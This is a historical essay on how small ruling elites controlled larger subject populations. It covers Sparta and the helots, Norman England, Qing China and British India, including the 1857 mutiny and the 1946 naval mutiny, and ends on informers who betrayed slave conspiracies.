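The familiar ratio of seven helots to one Spartan comes from Herodotus, who wrote that 5,000 Spartans fought the Persians at Plataea in 479 BC and that each brought seven helots. Scheidel, in *Helot Numbers*, tests the ratio by working out how many people the land could have fed. He assumes that half the land lay fallow each year, that farmers kept a sixth of the harvest for seed, and that a tenth of the rest spoiled. He also assumes that Spartans numbered about 30,000, including women and children, and that barley supplied 70 per cent of a helot's food.

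| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arable land | 115,000 ha | 145,000 ha |
| Land sown each year | 57,500 ha | 72,500 ha |
| Barley harvested per hectare | 650 kg | 900 kg |
| Total harvest | 37.4 million kg | 65.3 million kg |
| Left after seed and spoilage | 28.0 million kg | 48.9 million kg |
| Used by the Spartans | 11.3 million kg | 6.7 million kg |
| Left for the helots | 16.7 million kg | 42.2 million kg |
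| Barley each helot ate in a year | 241 kg | 193 kg |
| Number of helots | 69,000 | 219,000 |

Scheidel regards these figures as likely maximums, because the Spartans also traded some barley to the perioikoi and may not have farmed all the land. The figures imply two to eight helots per Spartan, with a middle value of about four.

Herodotus's figure of 35,000 helots at Plataea is hard to reconcile with Scheidel's population estimates. Scheidel puts the number of able-bodied helot men between 17,700 and 55,800, and his estimates average about 30,000. If that average is right, Sparta could not have found 35,000 even by taking every able-bodied helot man.

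The lower helot numbers make Spartan control easier to explain. In the earlier example, each militiaman could match three rebels. At that ratio, the roughly 8,000 Spartiate men of the early fifth century could have held off 24,000 rebels, which is more than all the adult male helots in Scheidel's lowest estimate but well under half of those in his highest. Even so, the helots were spread over about 1,400 square kilometres, and the Spartiates could not guard all of that area at once.

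### The means of control

Almost all the evidence about how the Spartans controlled the helots comes from outsiders. In *Researching the Helots*, Alcock compares the subject to a Rorschach test because historians fill gaps in the evidence with their own assumptions.

Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus*, written about AD 100, describes the krypteia, or secret service. Magistrates sent selected young men into the countryside with daggers and a few supplies. They hid during the day and at night killed any helot they caught on the roads. Sometimes they walked through the fields and killed the strongest workers. Plutarch probably took this from a lost work by Aristotle. Plato, writing earlier, mentioned the krypteia only as training in endurance. The historian Richard Talbert, quoted in Brewminate's *Spartan Krypteia*, thought it was meant more to "blood" young Spartiates than to hold down the helots.

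The few young men with daggers who made up the krypteia could hardly police the whole countryside, but a strong or popular helot who feared them had good reason not to stand out. The krypteia may therefore have discouraged the people most able to lead a revolt.

Plutarch also cites Aristotle as saying that the ephors, five officials whom the citizens elected each year, declared war on the helots when they took office, so that killing one would not be impious. Cartledge thinks Sparta may be the only state in history to have declared war on its own main workforce. The declaration dealt with a religious problem among the enforcers, since Greeks believed that murder polluted the killer, and Herodotus considered the Spartans exceptionally devout.

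Thucydides reports in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the Spartans killed about 2,000 helots after promising to free them. The Spartans had invited the helots to pick out the men who had fought best against the enemy, reasoning that the first to claim freedom would be the most likely to rebel. The chosen men put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. The Spartans soon "did away with them", and nobody knew how each man died.

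By Scheidel's figures, the 2,000 helots whom Thucydides says the Spartans killed would have been 3 to 10 per cent of all adult male helots, so Sparta would have lost a lot of labour by removing possible rebels this way. Historians disagree about whether the killing happened. Bloomsbury's *The Social Structure of Sparta*, a reading guide, lists Annalisa Paradiso among the doubters and David Harvey among those who believe Thucydides. Thucydides was a contemporary and a careful historian, but he was an Athenian reporting a Spartan secret. Thousands of helots later accepted similar offers of freedom, which is surprising if they knew what had happened to the 2,000.

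The Spartans also humiliated helots. According to Plutarch, they made helots drink too much strong wine and brought them into the messes to show young men what drunkenness was like. They also made them perform vulgar songs and dances. Myron of Priene, another Greek writer, says that every helot received a set number of blows each year whether or not he had done wrong, and that the Spartans punished masters who let their helots grow too strong. Myron was hostile to Sparta and may have exaggerated. If he was right, the Spartans disciplined one another as well as the helots, much as legislatures fined American planters who neglected their duties.

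Plutarch thought these cruelties began only after the helot revolt that followed the earthquake of about 464 BC, but he admired Lycurgus, Sparta's legendary lawgiver, and wanted to clear him of blame.

The Spartans offered some helots freedom in return for dangerous service. In 425 BC, when an Athenian force trapped Spartan soldiers on an island near Pylos in Messenia, helots ran the blockade with food because Sparta had promised to free those who succeeded. The next year, 700 helots marched to northern Greece as heavy infantry under Brasidas, a Spartan general. Thucydides says that the Spartans were glad of an excuse to send them out of the country. Sparta later freed Brasidas's men and settled them near the Messenian border. Hodkinson presumes that they helped catch runaway helots there.

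Over the next half-century, as Sparta ran short of citizens, thousands more helots gained their freedom by serving as soldiers. Only the state could free a helot, so a helot who wanted freedom had to be useful to Sparta as a whole, not just to one master.

### Whether the Spartans lived in fear

*Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* (2005), a book review, describes a long dispute about how much the Spartans feared the helots. Cartledge relies mainly on Thucydides and Aristotle to argue that the Spartans feared revolt and therefore treated the helots brutally. Roobaert, Talbert and Whitby think other historians have exaggerated the fear, the brutality or both.

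Cartledge can point to Thucydides's remark that precautions against the helots had always governed Spartan policy, but the Greek may mean only that security governed most of Sparta's dealings with the helots, which is a much weaker claim. Aristotle compared the helots to an enemy waiting for the Spartans to suffer some disaster. Sparta's treaty of 421 BC, which obliged Athens to help if the slaves rose, is better evidence, because the Spartans were admitting a weakness to a recent enemy.

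However, Spartiates took helots on campaign as servants and had helot women nurse their children. Spartan armies sometimes spent months abroad. Large revolts were rare, with one certain case in the fifth century and possibly another in about 490 BC.

Much of this evidence fits either view. The Spartans may have taken thousands of helots to Plataea because they trusted them, but doing so also removed possible rebels from Messenia while the army was away. Revolts may have been rare because the helots were fairly content, or because the precautions worked. The Spartans' fear probably rose and fell, as it did among South Carolina's legislators.

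According to *The Spartan Crucible* (Pellerin, 2024), Spartiates feared the laws, defeat and disgrace as well as the helots. These other fears probably strengthened elite cohesion, since a man who dreaded disgrace in front of his messmates had a strong reason to stand by them in battle.

### Absentee masters

Most Spartiates could not watch their more distant helots. Eastern Messenia was about 40 kilometres from Sparta and Pylos about 70, and the Spartiates' messes met in Sparta every evening. Wealthy families also owned land in several places. Hodkinson concludes that these owners were effectively absentees, although a Spartiate could walk to a farm in the valley around Sparta.

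Other people therefore had to manage the distant farms. An ancient dictionary defines *mnôionomoi* as "leaders of the helots". Hodkinson thinks they were the heads of important helot households, who ran estates for absent owners much as village officials did for Russian nobles who owned serfs. He suggests they gained privileges from this work and helped keep order in return. This would explain a good deal, but it rests on one dictionary entry and comparisons with other societies.

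Sharecropping also reduced the need for supervision, because a household that grew more could keep part of the extra. Some helots saved substantial sums. In the late third century BC, 6,000 helots in Laconia each paid 500 drachmas for their freedom, or 3 million drachmas in total.

But the helots' autonomy, which saved the Spartiates trouble, may also have helped rebels. Archaeologists who surveyed 40 square kilometres of western Messenia found only six settlements from the archaic period (before about 480 BC), including a village of well over a thousand people. Near Sparta, they found 87 sites, most of them small, in 70 square kilometres. In a large Messenian village, helots could meet daily, marry into other families and worship together at ancient tombs, and so learn whom to trust before they risked a revolt.

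Many helots left instead. Van Wees, in *Conquerors and Serfs*, thinks that small-scale desertion was a constant problem and that masters must have replaced some of the missing workers with imported slaves.

### The earthquake revolt

In about 464 BC an earthquake wrecked much of Sparta and killed many of its citizens. Plutarch says in his life of the Athenian general Cimon that helots rushed in from the fields to kill the survivors, but found that King Archidamus had already called the citizens to arms. The rebels then held Mount Ithome in Messenia. According to Thucydides, most of them were descendants of the conquered Messenians, and two towns of perioikoi joined them.

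The Spartan elite had faced a serious conflict a few years earlier. Thucydides says that Pausanias, the general who had commanded the Greeks at Plataea, promised helots freedom and citizenship if they joined him in a rising. The ephors walled him up in a temple building and starved him. His plot may have raised the helots' hopes, but no source says the Spartiates were still divided when the revolt began. The earthquake probably mattered more, because it suddenly reduced the number of Spartans who could fight. It also gave every helot a reason to act at the same time, as the news from Sicily did for slaves in Attica.

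The Spartans could not capture Ithome alone, so they called in their allies. Athens, known for its skill in sieges, sent a force under Cimon. When an assault failed, the Spartans began to fear that the Athenians might side with the rebels, and sent them home while keeping their other allies. The insulted Athenians broke off the alliance and joined Sparta's enemy Argos. *Cimon's Dismissal, Ephialtes' Revolution* reconsiders the order of these events and how serious the revolt was. If Thucydides is right about Sparta's motive, the Spartans feared outside help for the helots more than they feared offending a powerful ally.

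Thucydides says the rebels held out for ten years, but many historians think the siege was shorter. They surrendered on condition that they could leave the Peloponnese safely. Athens settled them at Naupactus, across the Gulf of Corinth. In 425 BC, Messenians from Naupactus came to Pylos and raided Spartan territory.

### Cinadon's plot

The number of Spartiates fell steadily during the fifth century BC. War and the earthquake killed some, but inheritance probably reduced their number more. Singor argues in *Spartan Land Lots and Helot Rents* that even if Sparta had once divided land equally, inheritance and differences in family size would have made holdings unequal within a generation or two. Men who became too poor to supply their mess lost full citizenship, so Sparta was producing free men who had military experience and a grievance.

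Cinadon was one of the free men without full rights. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that in about 397 BC an informer told the ephors that Cinadon was planning a revolt. Cinadon had taken the informer to the marketplace and asked him to count the Spartiates. The informer counted a king, the ephors, the elders and about 40 others, roughly 75 men in all, among more than 4,000 people. Cinadon called the Spartiates enemies and everyone else allies. He said that helots, freed helots, poorer Spartans and perioikoi all hated the Spartiates so much that they would gladly "eat them raw". He added that the soldiers among them already had weapons and the rest could use tools such as axes and sickles.

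The ephors were afraid to arrest Cinadon in the city because they did not know how many people were involved. They sent him to Messenia on an official errand with men who had secret orders to seize him. He named his accomplices, and when the ephors asked why he had plotted, he said he wanted "to be inferior to no one" in Sparta. The Spartans then whipped him and his accomplices as they dragged them through the city.

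Cinadon's plot is weak evidence of what helots thought. The remark about eating Spartiates raw is an informer's report of a conspirator's claim about other people, and the informer also said that few had joined. Xenophon does not name any helot who took part. The plot is better evidence of a split among the people who enforced Spartan rule. Cinadon had carried out missions for the ephors before, and they trusted him enough that the false errand they gave him seemed normal.

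### The loss of Messenia

In 371 BC the Thebans defeated Sparta at Leuctra. Hawkins (2011), in *Spartans and Perioikoi*, notes that four of the six main divisions of the army were there, but most of its soldiers were not Spartiates. Xenophon says that about 700 Spartiates were present and about 400 of them died. Aristotle later wrote that Sparta had been left with fewer than 1,000 citizens. If the number of helots had not changed, there were now at least 20 adult male helots for every Spartiate man, and perhaps more than 60.

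Several of Sparta's allies deserted it after the defeat. In the winter of 370–369 BC, the Theban general Epameinondas invaded Laconia with a large army that included Arcadians, Argives and Eleans from the Peloponnese. Some perioikoi and many helots joined him. The Spartans promised freedom to helots who would defend the city, and more than 6,000 came forward. Xenophon says this number frightened the Spartans until their mercenaries proved loyal and troops arrived from Corinth and other allied cities.

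Epameinondas freed Messenia and founded a fortified city, Messene, beside Mount Ithome, though he did not take Sparta itself. Kennell, in *Agreste genus*, estimates that Sparta lost a third of its territory, over half its arable land and most of its helots. The helots of Laconia stayed under Spartan rule for centuries more. Kennell thinks they lacked a shared identity like the Messenians', but they also lived closer to their masters and had no foreign army to protect them after the Thebans left.

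### What the Spartans needed from the helots

Sparta offers little support for the claim that rule needs the consent of the ruled. The Spartans declared war on the helots every year and made no known effort to persuade them that they owed Sparta obedience. Thousands of helots volunteered to fight for Sparta, but in return for freedom, which suggests that they did not want to remain helots.

Sparta's history fits much better with the claim that rule needs the cooperation of its enforcers. Between 479 and 371 BC, the number of Spartiates fell by about seven-eighths, yet Messenia did not free itself. The perioikoi and other allies made up for many of the missing citizens, and Sparta lost Messenia within two years of the defeat that drove some of those allies away. The Spartiates' unity was important but not sufficient, because in the end there were too few of them to rule without help.

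The Spartans also depended heavily on helot crops, and without Messenia's harvests Sparta never again became the leading power in Greece. But it was a Theban invasion that cut off those harvests, and no surviving source describes helots winning a concession by refusing to farm. Any helot household that neglected its fields would have gone hungry too. Helots gained more from military service, which Sparta could not easily compel once it ran short of citizens.

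## Conquest elites and the armies of the conquered

In other conquest regimes the ruling group was even smaller, relative to its subjects, than the Spartiates were. Perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 people from Normandy and its neighbours settled among nearly 2 million English people after 1066. In seventeenth-century China there were several hundred Chinese to every Manchu, and Europeans in British India were scarcer still. None of these groups could fill all the posts that governing required, so each had to choose which work to keep and which to leave to the conquered.

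### Norman England

William of Normandy landed in 1066 with about 7,000 men and defeated the English king, Harold, at Hastings. He then gave his followers nearly all the positions from which someone could organise a war. By 1086, when his officials surveyed landholding in Domesday Book, about 200 barons, nearly all from France, held roughly half the land, and only two English laymen still had large estates directly from the king. Normans also took over most of the bishoprics and the office of sheriff, the king's agent in each county. By 1100 they had perhaps 500 castles, for which English labourers had dug the ditches and raised the mounds. A few horsemen could ride out from a castle against a rising and retreat to it if the rising was too large.

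The Normans changed much less at the local level. Courts went on meeting in each county and its subdivisions, and mostly applied English custom. English villagers collected a land tax that earlier kings had devised. The Domesday officials relied on local juries for information about who held which land, and in Cambridgeshire, where lists of jurors survive, half the jurors were English.

English soldiers fought for the Normans too. William led English troops against rebels in Exeter in 1068 and took others to fight in France in 1073. The English could bargain while their conquerors were fighting one another, but not afterwards. In 1088 many Norman barons rebelled against William's son, William Rufus, who appealed to the English for help and promised them better laws and no unjust taxes. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, they helped him, but he soon broke his promises.

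William had already shown that he could do without the cooperation of a whole region. After revolts in northern England in 1069, his army burned crops and killed livestock, and many thousands of people starved. Domesday Book still listed much of Yorkshire as waste 17 years later. William needed English work and taxes, but he could afford to lose Yorkshire's because the rest of the country still supplied them.

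### Qing China

The Manchus, who came from north-east of the Great Wall, took Beijing in 1644 during a Chinese civil war and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. In 1648, when China had perhaps 150 million people, the registers of the banners, the units that made up the Manchus' army, listed roughly 55,000 Manchu men, 29,000 Mongols and 46,000 Chinese, as well as many bondservants. About a third of the free men in the conquering army were Chinese.

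About half the banner soldiers guarded Beijing. Most of the rest lived with their families in separate quarters of about 20 other cities, where the government paid them a stipend and barred them from trade. This kept them distinct from the Chinese and ready to march against a rebellion, but there were too few of them to police the countryside.

The Green Standard Army, a Chinese force, did most of the policing in Qing China. In the eighteenth century it had about 600,000 men, more than twice as many as the Manchu-led banners. The government scattered its soldiers among thousands of small posts, where they could catch bandits but could not easily unite against the dynasty. Each of the six main ministries in Beijing had two heads, one Manchu and one Chinese. Chinese magistrates ran most of the country's roughly 1,300 counties and depended on local clerks and landowners to collect taxes.

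The arrangement nearly failed in 1673, when Chinese generals who had helped to conquer the south rebelled and took much of it for themselves. The emperor needed eight years to defeat them, and relied largely on other Chinese troops. In the 1850s neither the banners nor the Green Standard Army could defeat the Taiping rebels, so the court let Chinese officials raise new armies in their own provinces. These armies saved the dynasty, but many of their soldiers were more loyal to their commanders than to the emperor. In October 1911 Chinese soldiers mutinied in the city of Wuchang, and most of the southern provinces broke away within two months. Yuan Shikai, a Chinese general who controlled the dynasty's best remaining troops, then negotiated its abdication.

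### Who conquered India

The East India Company, a London trading company with its own armies, controlled most of India by the 1850s. It had fewer than 1,000 senior civil officials for about 200 million people, so Indian clerks, tax collectors and village officers did nearly all the everyday work of government.

David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, puts the army in 1857 at 232,224 Indian soldiers and 45,522 Europeans, with one European soldier for every 4,400 Indians in the whole population. About 100,000 more Indians served as ordinary police and revenue messengers.

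The historian J. R. Seeley thought such numbers explained how Britain had conquered India. In *The Expansion of England* (1883), he argued that England had conquered India, and still held it, "by means of Indian troops paid with Indian money". He pointed out that there were only about 12 million English people when the conquest began, and that they could not subdue 3 million American colonists. Yet three years after Waterloo, Britain had more than 100,000 men in the field in India, and its Indian wars added nothing to the national debt.

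| Year | European troops | Indian troops | Indian troops per European |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 5.0 |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 1857 | 45,000 | 235,000 | 5.2 |
| Early 1880s | 65,000 | 135,000 | 2.1 |

The Company seems to have had more sepoys (Indian infantrymen) than Europeans even in its first important victories, such as Plassey in 1757. Seeley thought Indians were willing to serve because they did not yet see themselves as one nation, so a sepoy from Madras did not think he was betraying his country when he fought the Marathas of western India.

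These figures refute the popular story, which Seeley mocked, that a few brave Englishmen conquered India by themselves. The Europeans were still important. British officers commanded the Indian regiments, the navy kept rival powers away, and the Company paid its soldiers more regularly than many Indian rulers did.

Gandhi (1909) wrote in *Indian Home Rule*, his English version of *Hind Swaraj*, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them" (quoted in UCLA's *Hind Swaraj*). He blamed Indians who had helped the East India Company's officers, bought its goods and asked it to intervene in princes' quarrels. He also thought the attractions of modern civilisation kept Indians submissive. Rothermund, in *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, finds the reasons for Gandhi's later campaign of non-cooperation in *Hind Swaraj*.

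Seeley and Gandhi disagreed about whose cooperation mattered. Seeley wrote mainly about soldiers, whereas Gandhi meant almost everyone who dealt with the British. But a peasant who paid his land tax for fear that soldiers might seize his property had much less choice than a man who enlisted for the pay.

During Gandhi's campaign of 1920 to 1922, many students left government schools and some lawyers gave up their practices. Nearly all soldiers kept serving and most taxpayers kept paying, and British rule survived. But Gandhi called off the campaign after a crowd killed 22 policemen, before he had tried a general refusal to pay taxes, so this is only weak evidence against his claim that British rule needed Indian cooperation.

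### Why the Bengal Army rebelled

Indian soldiers had already withdrawn their cooperation on a huge scale in 1857. The East India Company kept separate armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. The Bengal Army was the largest, with 135,767 Indian troops, and most of its infantrymen were high-caste Hindus from Oudh and nearby districts in northern India.

In early 1857 a rumour spread that the Company had greased the cartridges for a new rifle with cow and pig fat. Soldiers had to bite the cartridges open, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. Many sepoys believed that the government meant to destroy their caste and convert them to Christianity. Most twentieth-century historians considered the defence of religion the main cause of the mutiny.

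David argues that pay and careers mattered more. A sepoy's basic pay had stayed at seven rupees a month for decades while prices rose. The Company had cut the extra allowances for serving in newly conquered provinces, which led to mutinies in the 1840s. Indian officers rose slowly, by seniority, and could never command a regiment. From 1856 new recruits had to agree to serve overseas. High-caste families also feared losing their near-monopoly of places in the army as the Company began to recruit more widely.

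The mutineers' behaviour partly supports him. They usually seized the local treasury first, and many regiments kept their ranks, drills and courts martial and put themselves under an Indian ruler. Rebel governments competed on wages, with Delhi promising sepoys 10 rupees a month and Lucknow 12. In Faizabad, Indian officers took the titles, horses and carriages of the British officers they had driven out. David concludes that the mutineers were looking for a better employer, as soldiers in northern India had long done.

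But men who were fighting for their religion would also have needed money and discipline. In a study that David discusses, Tapti Roy found that the rebels in central India always justified themselves in religious terms. Ambitious officers may have used the cartridge rumour to win support, but this could work only because many soldiers believed it. On either view, the sepoys had served as long as they found the terms acceptable, and cared little whether British rule was rightful.

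### How the British survived

On 10 May 1857 three regiments mutinied at Meerut. They marched about 40 miles to Delhi, where no European regiment was stationed and three infantry regiments joined them. The rebels declared the Mughal emperor their ruler. By late June, 39 of the 74 regular Bengal infantry regiments had at least partly mutinied or been disbanded, and the British had disarmed 13 more as a precaution.

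David estimates what had happened to the army's regular troops and irregular cavalry by the end of the year.

| Bengal troops | Mutinied | Disarmed or disbanded | Stayed loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 40,412 | 26,681 | 6,065 |
| Irregular cavalry | 3,309 | 3,120 | 2,149 |

Only one in ten of these Indian soldiers stayed loyal and kept his weapons. In Oudh, British rule collapsed almost everywhere except in a besieged compound in Lucknow. The British had not seriously split, but they still could not hold the province once the Indian soldiers turned against them.

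About 32,000 other Indian soldiers, in local corps and irregular forces, stayed loyal, many of them in the Punjab. The Madras and Bombay armies together had about 96,000 Indian troops. The Madras Army did not mutiny, and the Bombay Army had only a handful of mutinies. David thinks about 50,000 trained soldiers actively fought the British, so more than twice as many stayed in British service.

Many of the Bombay Army's sepoys came from the same part of northern India as the Bengal Army's, but the Bombay Army had never accepted caste as a reason for refusing duties, and it mixed these men with recruits from elsewhere. A soldier's origins therefore cannot fully explain whether he rebelled, and his army's terms of service and habits probably mattered too.

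The British also recruited quickly in the Punjab, which they had conquered only in 1849. Many Sikhs there had bitter memories of Mughal rule and resented the Bengal sepoys who had taken part in the British conquest. The British offered the Sikhs regular pay and a chance of plunder. The London Gazette reported in 1859 that the Guides (a frontier corps), the 4th Sikhs and the Kumaon Battalion (a Gurkha unit) had gone from the Punjab to join the army outside Delhi.

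By one estimate, this army had about 3,000 British regulars, 6,000 Punjabis, Sikhs and Gurkhas, and 2,200 Kashmiris, so nearly three-quarters of its men were not British. It faced about 12,000 sepoys and perhaps 30,000 other fighters, and recaptured Delhi for Britain in September.

Indian princes also helped the British, though not always reliably. By 1857 almost every princely state had a contingent of soldiers paid by its ruler and commanded by British officers, according to Chesney's *Indian Polity* (1868). Most of the Gwalior contingent mutinied in June and then demanded that Scindia, the Maharaja of Gwalior, lead them against the British at Agra. He used pay and promises to keep the men in Gwalior for four months, until the British had retaken Delhi.

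The British agent at Gwalior thought the revolt would have become far more dangerous if Scindia had joined it. Scindia apparently stayed out because he expected Britain to win. He may also have been hedging, since a November 1857 letter attributed to him congratulates a rebel prince on driving out the English. Like the Jamaican Maroons in 1760, he had to guess which side would win, and by acting on his guess he made that side more likely to win.

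Reinforcements eventually raised the number of European troops to about 98,000. They did much of the fighting in Oudh and central India in 1858, alongside several thousand soldiers from Nepal. But most of the troops from Britain arrived after the capture of Delhi, so during the worst months the British had to rely on the Europeans already in the region and on Indians. If the rest of the Indian soldiers had rebelled, each European soldier would have faced about five trained opponents.

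### The army after 1857

In 1858 the British government took over the Company's territories and armies. In March 1859 a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, recommended a permanent European force of about 80,000 men and a limit on Indian troops.

| Army | European troops | Maximum Indian troops per European |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 50,000 | 2 |
| Madras | 15,000 | 3 |
| Bombay | 15,000 | 3 |

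The limits covered only cavalry and infantry, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1930). By then, the whole army had about 2.4 Indian soldiers for each British one. The army also grouped each European regiment with about two Indian ones, so that no major station would be without European troops, as Delhi had been.

The Peel Commission wanted Europeans to control nearly all the artillery. By 1865, according to Hansard, there were 12,000 to 13,000 European gunners in India. Small Indian detachments, with two or three guns each, served only in places that the British considered too hot for Europeans. The British could therefore let Indian soldiers outnumber European soldiers two to one without giving the Indians an equal chance in a fight.

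Officials disagreed about how to keep the Indian troops from uniting. The Peel Commission proposed mixing castes and peoples within each regiment. Charles Wood, the minister for India, wanted regiments to differ, so that if one mutinied the next would be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". In 1862 the government of India tried several systems at once. Some regiments recruited from a single group, some had a separate company for each group, and 15 mixed the groups together.

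Officers in the mixed regiments began to report that men who served together for years forgot their differences and became loyal to the regiment. The government saw this as a danger and abolished full mixing in the Bengal Army in 1883. It also moved most recruitment to the Punjab, Nepal and the north-west frontier. By 1893 only 9 of the army's 64 infantry regiments consisted of high-caste Hindus.

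The British also made concessions, as the services version predicts. Indian officers, many of whom had led the mutineers, received more responsibility and better pay. The top rate for an Indian company commander in the infantry rose from 67 to 100 rupees a month. Ordinary sepoys still earned 7 rupees until 1895, when the government raised their pay to 9. There had been no mutiny to force this increase, but too few men were enlisting because they could find better work.

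There were 20 mutinies in the Indian forces between 1858 and 1947, half of them during the world wars. Most of those before 1914 resembled strikes over pay or conditions. The worst during the First World War took place in Singapore in 1915, when half a regiment rebelled and 34 people died. David credits both the improved conditions and the new precautions for the long period of relative calm, but the British introduced them at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which did more.

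### The naval mutiny of 1946

The Second World War undid many of these precautions. The Indian Army grew to more than 2 million men, far too many to balance with British troops. Thousands of Indian soldiers captured at Singapore joined the Indian National Army, which fought on Japan's side to drive the British out. When the British put three of its officers on trial in late 1945, huge crowds protested in their support.

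On 18 February 1946, sailors at a naval signals school in Bombay refused to obey orders. They were angry about bad food, poor living conditions and a commanding officer who insulted them in racist terms. They used the school's radios to spread the news, and more than 10,000 sailors on 56 ships and shore stations eventually joined. Some ships flew the flags of the Indian National Congress, the Muslim League and the Communist Party together. Workers in Bombay held a general strike in support.

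The British gathered a stronger force, and leaders of both Congress and the Muslim League urged the sailors to surrender. These leaders expected to govern soon and did not want to inherit armed forces that chose which orders to follow. The mutiny ended within about a week, and the navy later dismissed 476 men.

Historians disagree about how much the mutiny hastened independence. P. B. Chakraborty, an Indian judge, recalled that Clement Attlee, the prime minister who oversaw Britain's withdrawal, told him in 1956 that one of the main reasons for leaving was the weakening loyalty of Indian soldiers and sailors. This account is hard to rely on because Chakraborty wrote it down about 20 years after the conversation, and no record from the time is known.

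The dates also suggest that the mutiny was not decisive. The government announced on 19 February that three ministers would go to India to negotiate self-government, but the cabinet had decided in January to send them. The war had left Britain deeply in debt, and Attlee's party was already committed to Indian self-government.

The mutiny may still have made delay look more dangerous. General Hastings Ismay, a senior British military adviser, thought the government could deal with an armed revolt as long as the Indian Army did its duty, but that things would be very different if the army changed sides. Most of the army was still obeying orders in 1946, but the British could no longer be sure it would keep obeying if they tried to stay against the wishes of Congress, which had just won elections in most provinces.

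### Whether the British needed Indians or only some of them

Gandhi was right that the British could not have ruled India without Indians. In 1857 they lost Oudh when their soldiers there rebelled, and they needed Punjabis, Gurkhas and Kashmiris to retake Delhi. This supports the claim that rulers need the services of the ruled, but not the claim that they need their consent, since many of these men fought for pay, for plunder or against an old enemy.

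But the British did not need any particular group to cooperate. Suppose that a regime can recruit from five regions and needs soldiers from any three. If one or two regions refuse to serve, their people lose their wages and perhaps their villages, and the regime survives. If three refuse together, the regime falls, but each region has good reason to wait until it is sure of the others. The regime therefore depends on the five regions as a whole, but each region has little power over it.

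This is close to what happened in 1857. The high-caste sepoys of northern India had been the largest group in the army, and after they rebelled the British mostly replaced them. Wood's plan for regiments that would fire on one another was meant to keep the groups from ever refusing orders together. The divisions already existed, since Sikhs had reasons to dislike both the Mughals and the Bengal sepoys. The British worked to preserve these divisions, most clearly when they broke up the mixed regiments because the men were getting on too well.

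Replacing one group also made the British more dependent on another. By 1914 about half of the Indian Army came from the Punjab. In 1906 the province's government passed a bill to tighten its control over farmers in the new canal settlements, many of whom were old soldiers or had relatives in the army. Protests spread the next year, and officials worried about their effect on the troops. The viceroy, Lord Minto, vetoed the bill.

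## Informants and the betrayal of slave conspiracies

Sparta's ephors could arrest Cinadon quietly because an informer had told them of his plot. Rulers who live apart from the people they rule often need such warnings. Spartiates dined in Sparta, away from the Messenian villages where helots talked, and few overseers knew what slaves said in their cabins at night. Even masters who lived with their slaves could miss a great deal. In 1822 a court in Charleston, South Carolina, hanged three of Governor Thomas Bennett's household servants, including one he especially trusted, for joining a plot to kill the city's white people.

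A warning lets a small ruling group confront rebels one group at a time. In the muster example, 300 militiamen lose to five estates that rise together. If the militia learns of the plan a day early, it can go to each estate in turn and face only 200 people there, or arrest the leaders before the revolt begins.

### Why large plots leak

If each person who knows about a plot has a 1 per cent chance of informing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody informs is about 37 per cent for 100 people (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 5 per cent for 300 people (0.99³⁰⁰).

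| Chance that each person informs | 7 people know | 100 people know | 300 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 1% | 93% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

A secret shared by 300 people has at least an even chance of surviving only if each person's chance of informing is no more than about 1 in 430. A plot can therefore fail even if nearly everyone who knows of it is loyal.

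People do not decide independently whether to inform. Friends who trust one another may all keep silent, which would make a secret last longer than these figures suggest. But anyone who expects someone else to talk has a reason to talk first, because courts often spared informers and hanged people who had said nothing.

Planners could reduce the risk by telling fewer people. If only ten leaders on each of the five estates know the plan, it has a 61 per cent chance of staying secret. The other 950 people must then decide on the night whether to join, and many may wait to see what happens. Nat Turner took roughly this approach in Virginia in 1831. *Information Control in Early 19th Century American Slave Societies* (Finegar, 2025) describes how he planned for weeks with only a handful of men. Nobody betrayed him in time to stop the revolt, but fewer people joined than he had hoped.

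### Rewards and other reasons for informing

Freedom was the most valuable reward a government could offer. The historian Nic Butler (2020) has found seven occasions between 1708 and 1822 when South Carolina's legislature paid to free slaves, ten people in all. Four gained freedom for helping against outside enemies, two were the wife and child of one of those four, and one had revealed a cure for rattlesnake bites. When the legislature freed July for fighting the Stono rebels, it paid his owner £1,000 in local currency, about £143 sterling, and said it wanted to encourage other slaves to follow his example.

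Only two of the ten people on Butler's list, Peter Prioleau and George Wilson, earned their freedom by reporting a slave plot. They were the first informers in the Charleston affair of 1822, and the state also gave each of them $50 a year for life. Joe LaRoche, who went with Wilson to report the plot, is not on the list, so a slave who informed could hardly count on being freed.

Jamaica was more generous after Tacky's revolt. Its 1760 act freed 18 people by name (*An Act to make free several negro and mulatto slaves*, Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World). Each received £5, about a tenth of the price of a slave, and another £5 every year for life. The act praised them both for "discovering" conspiracies and for helping to suppress the rebellion, so it is unclear how many were informers.

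Many informers also had close ties to white people. In 1816 a planter's "favorite and confidential slave" revealed a plot in Camden, South Carolina, that had only 15 or 20 members. Spady (2011) argues in *Power and Confession* that plots leaked this way because organizers recruited through family and friends, so news eventually reached someone who was also attached to a white household.

Wilson and LaRoche fit this pattern. They belonged to the same Methodist class as Rolla Bennett, one of the governor's servants, and LaRoche was the former husband of Rolla's wife. When Rolla told them about the planned rising, Wilson wept and begged both men to stay out of it. He thought taking part would be a mortal sin. LaRoche told the court that betraying a "bosom friend" seemed wicked, but that saving so many lives mattered more.

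Other informers feared punishment. Anyone who expected a plot to fail had reason to worry about what the authorities would do to people who had known and kept quiet. Rivalries among slaves may have mattered too, but they are harder to document. According to the Charleston court, the plot's alleged leader, Denmark Vesey, said the charge against him was false and that Black people had made it because they hated him.

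### Four alleged plots

| Place and year | Where the accusation came from | People executed |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua, 1736 | Slaves' remarks, then prisoners' confessions | 88 |
| New York, 1741 | A white servant, then prisoners' confessions | 33 |
| Virginia, 1800 | Slaves who warned white planters | About 26 |
| Charleston, 1822 | Slaves who told their owners, then prisoners' confessions | 35 |

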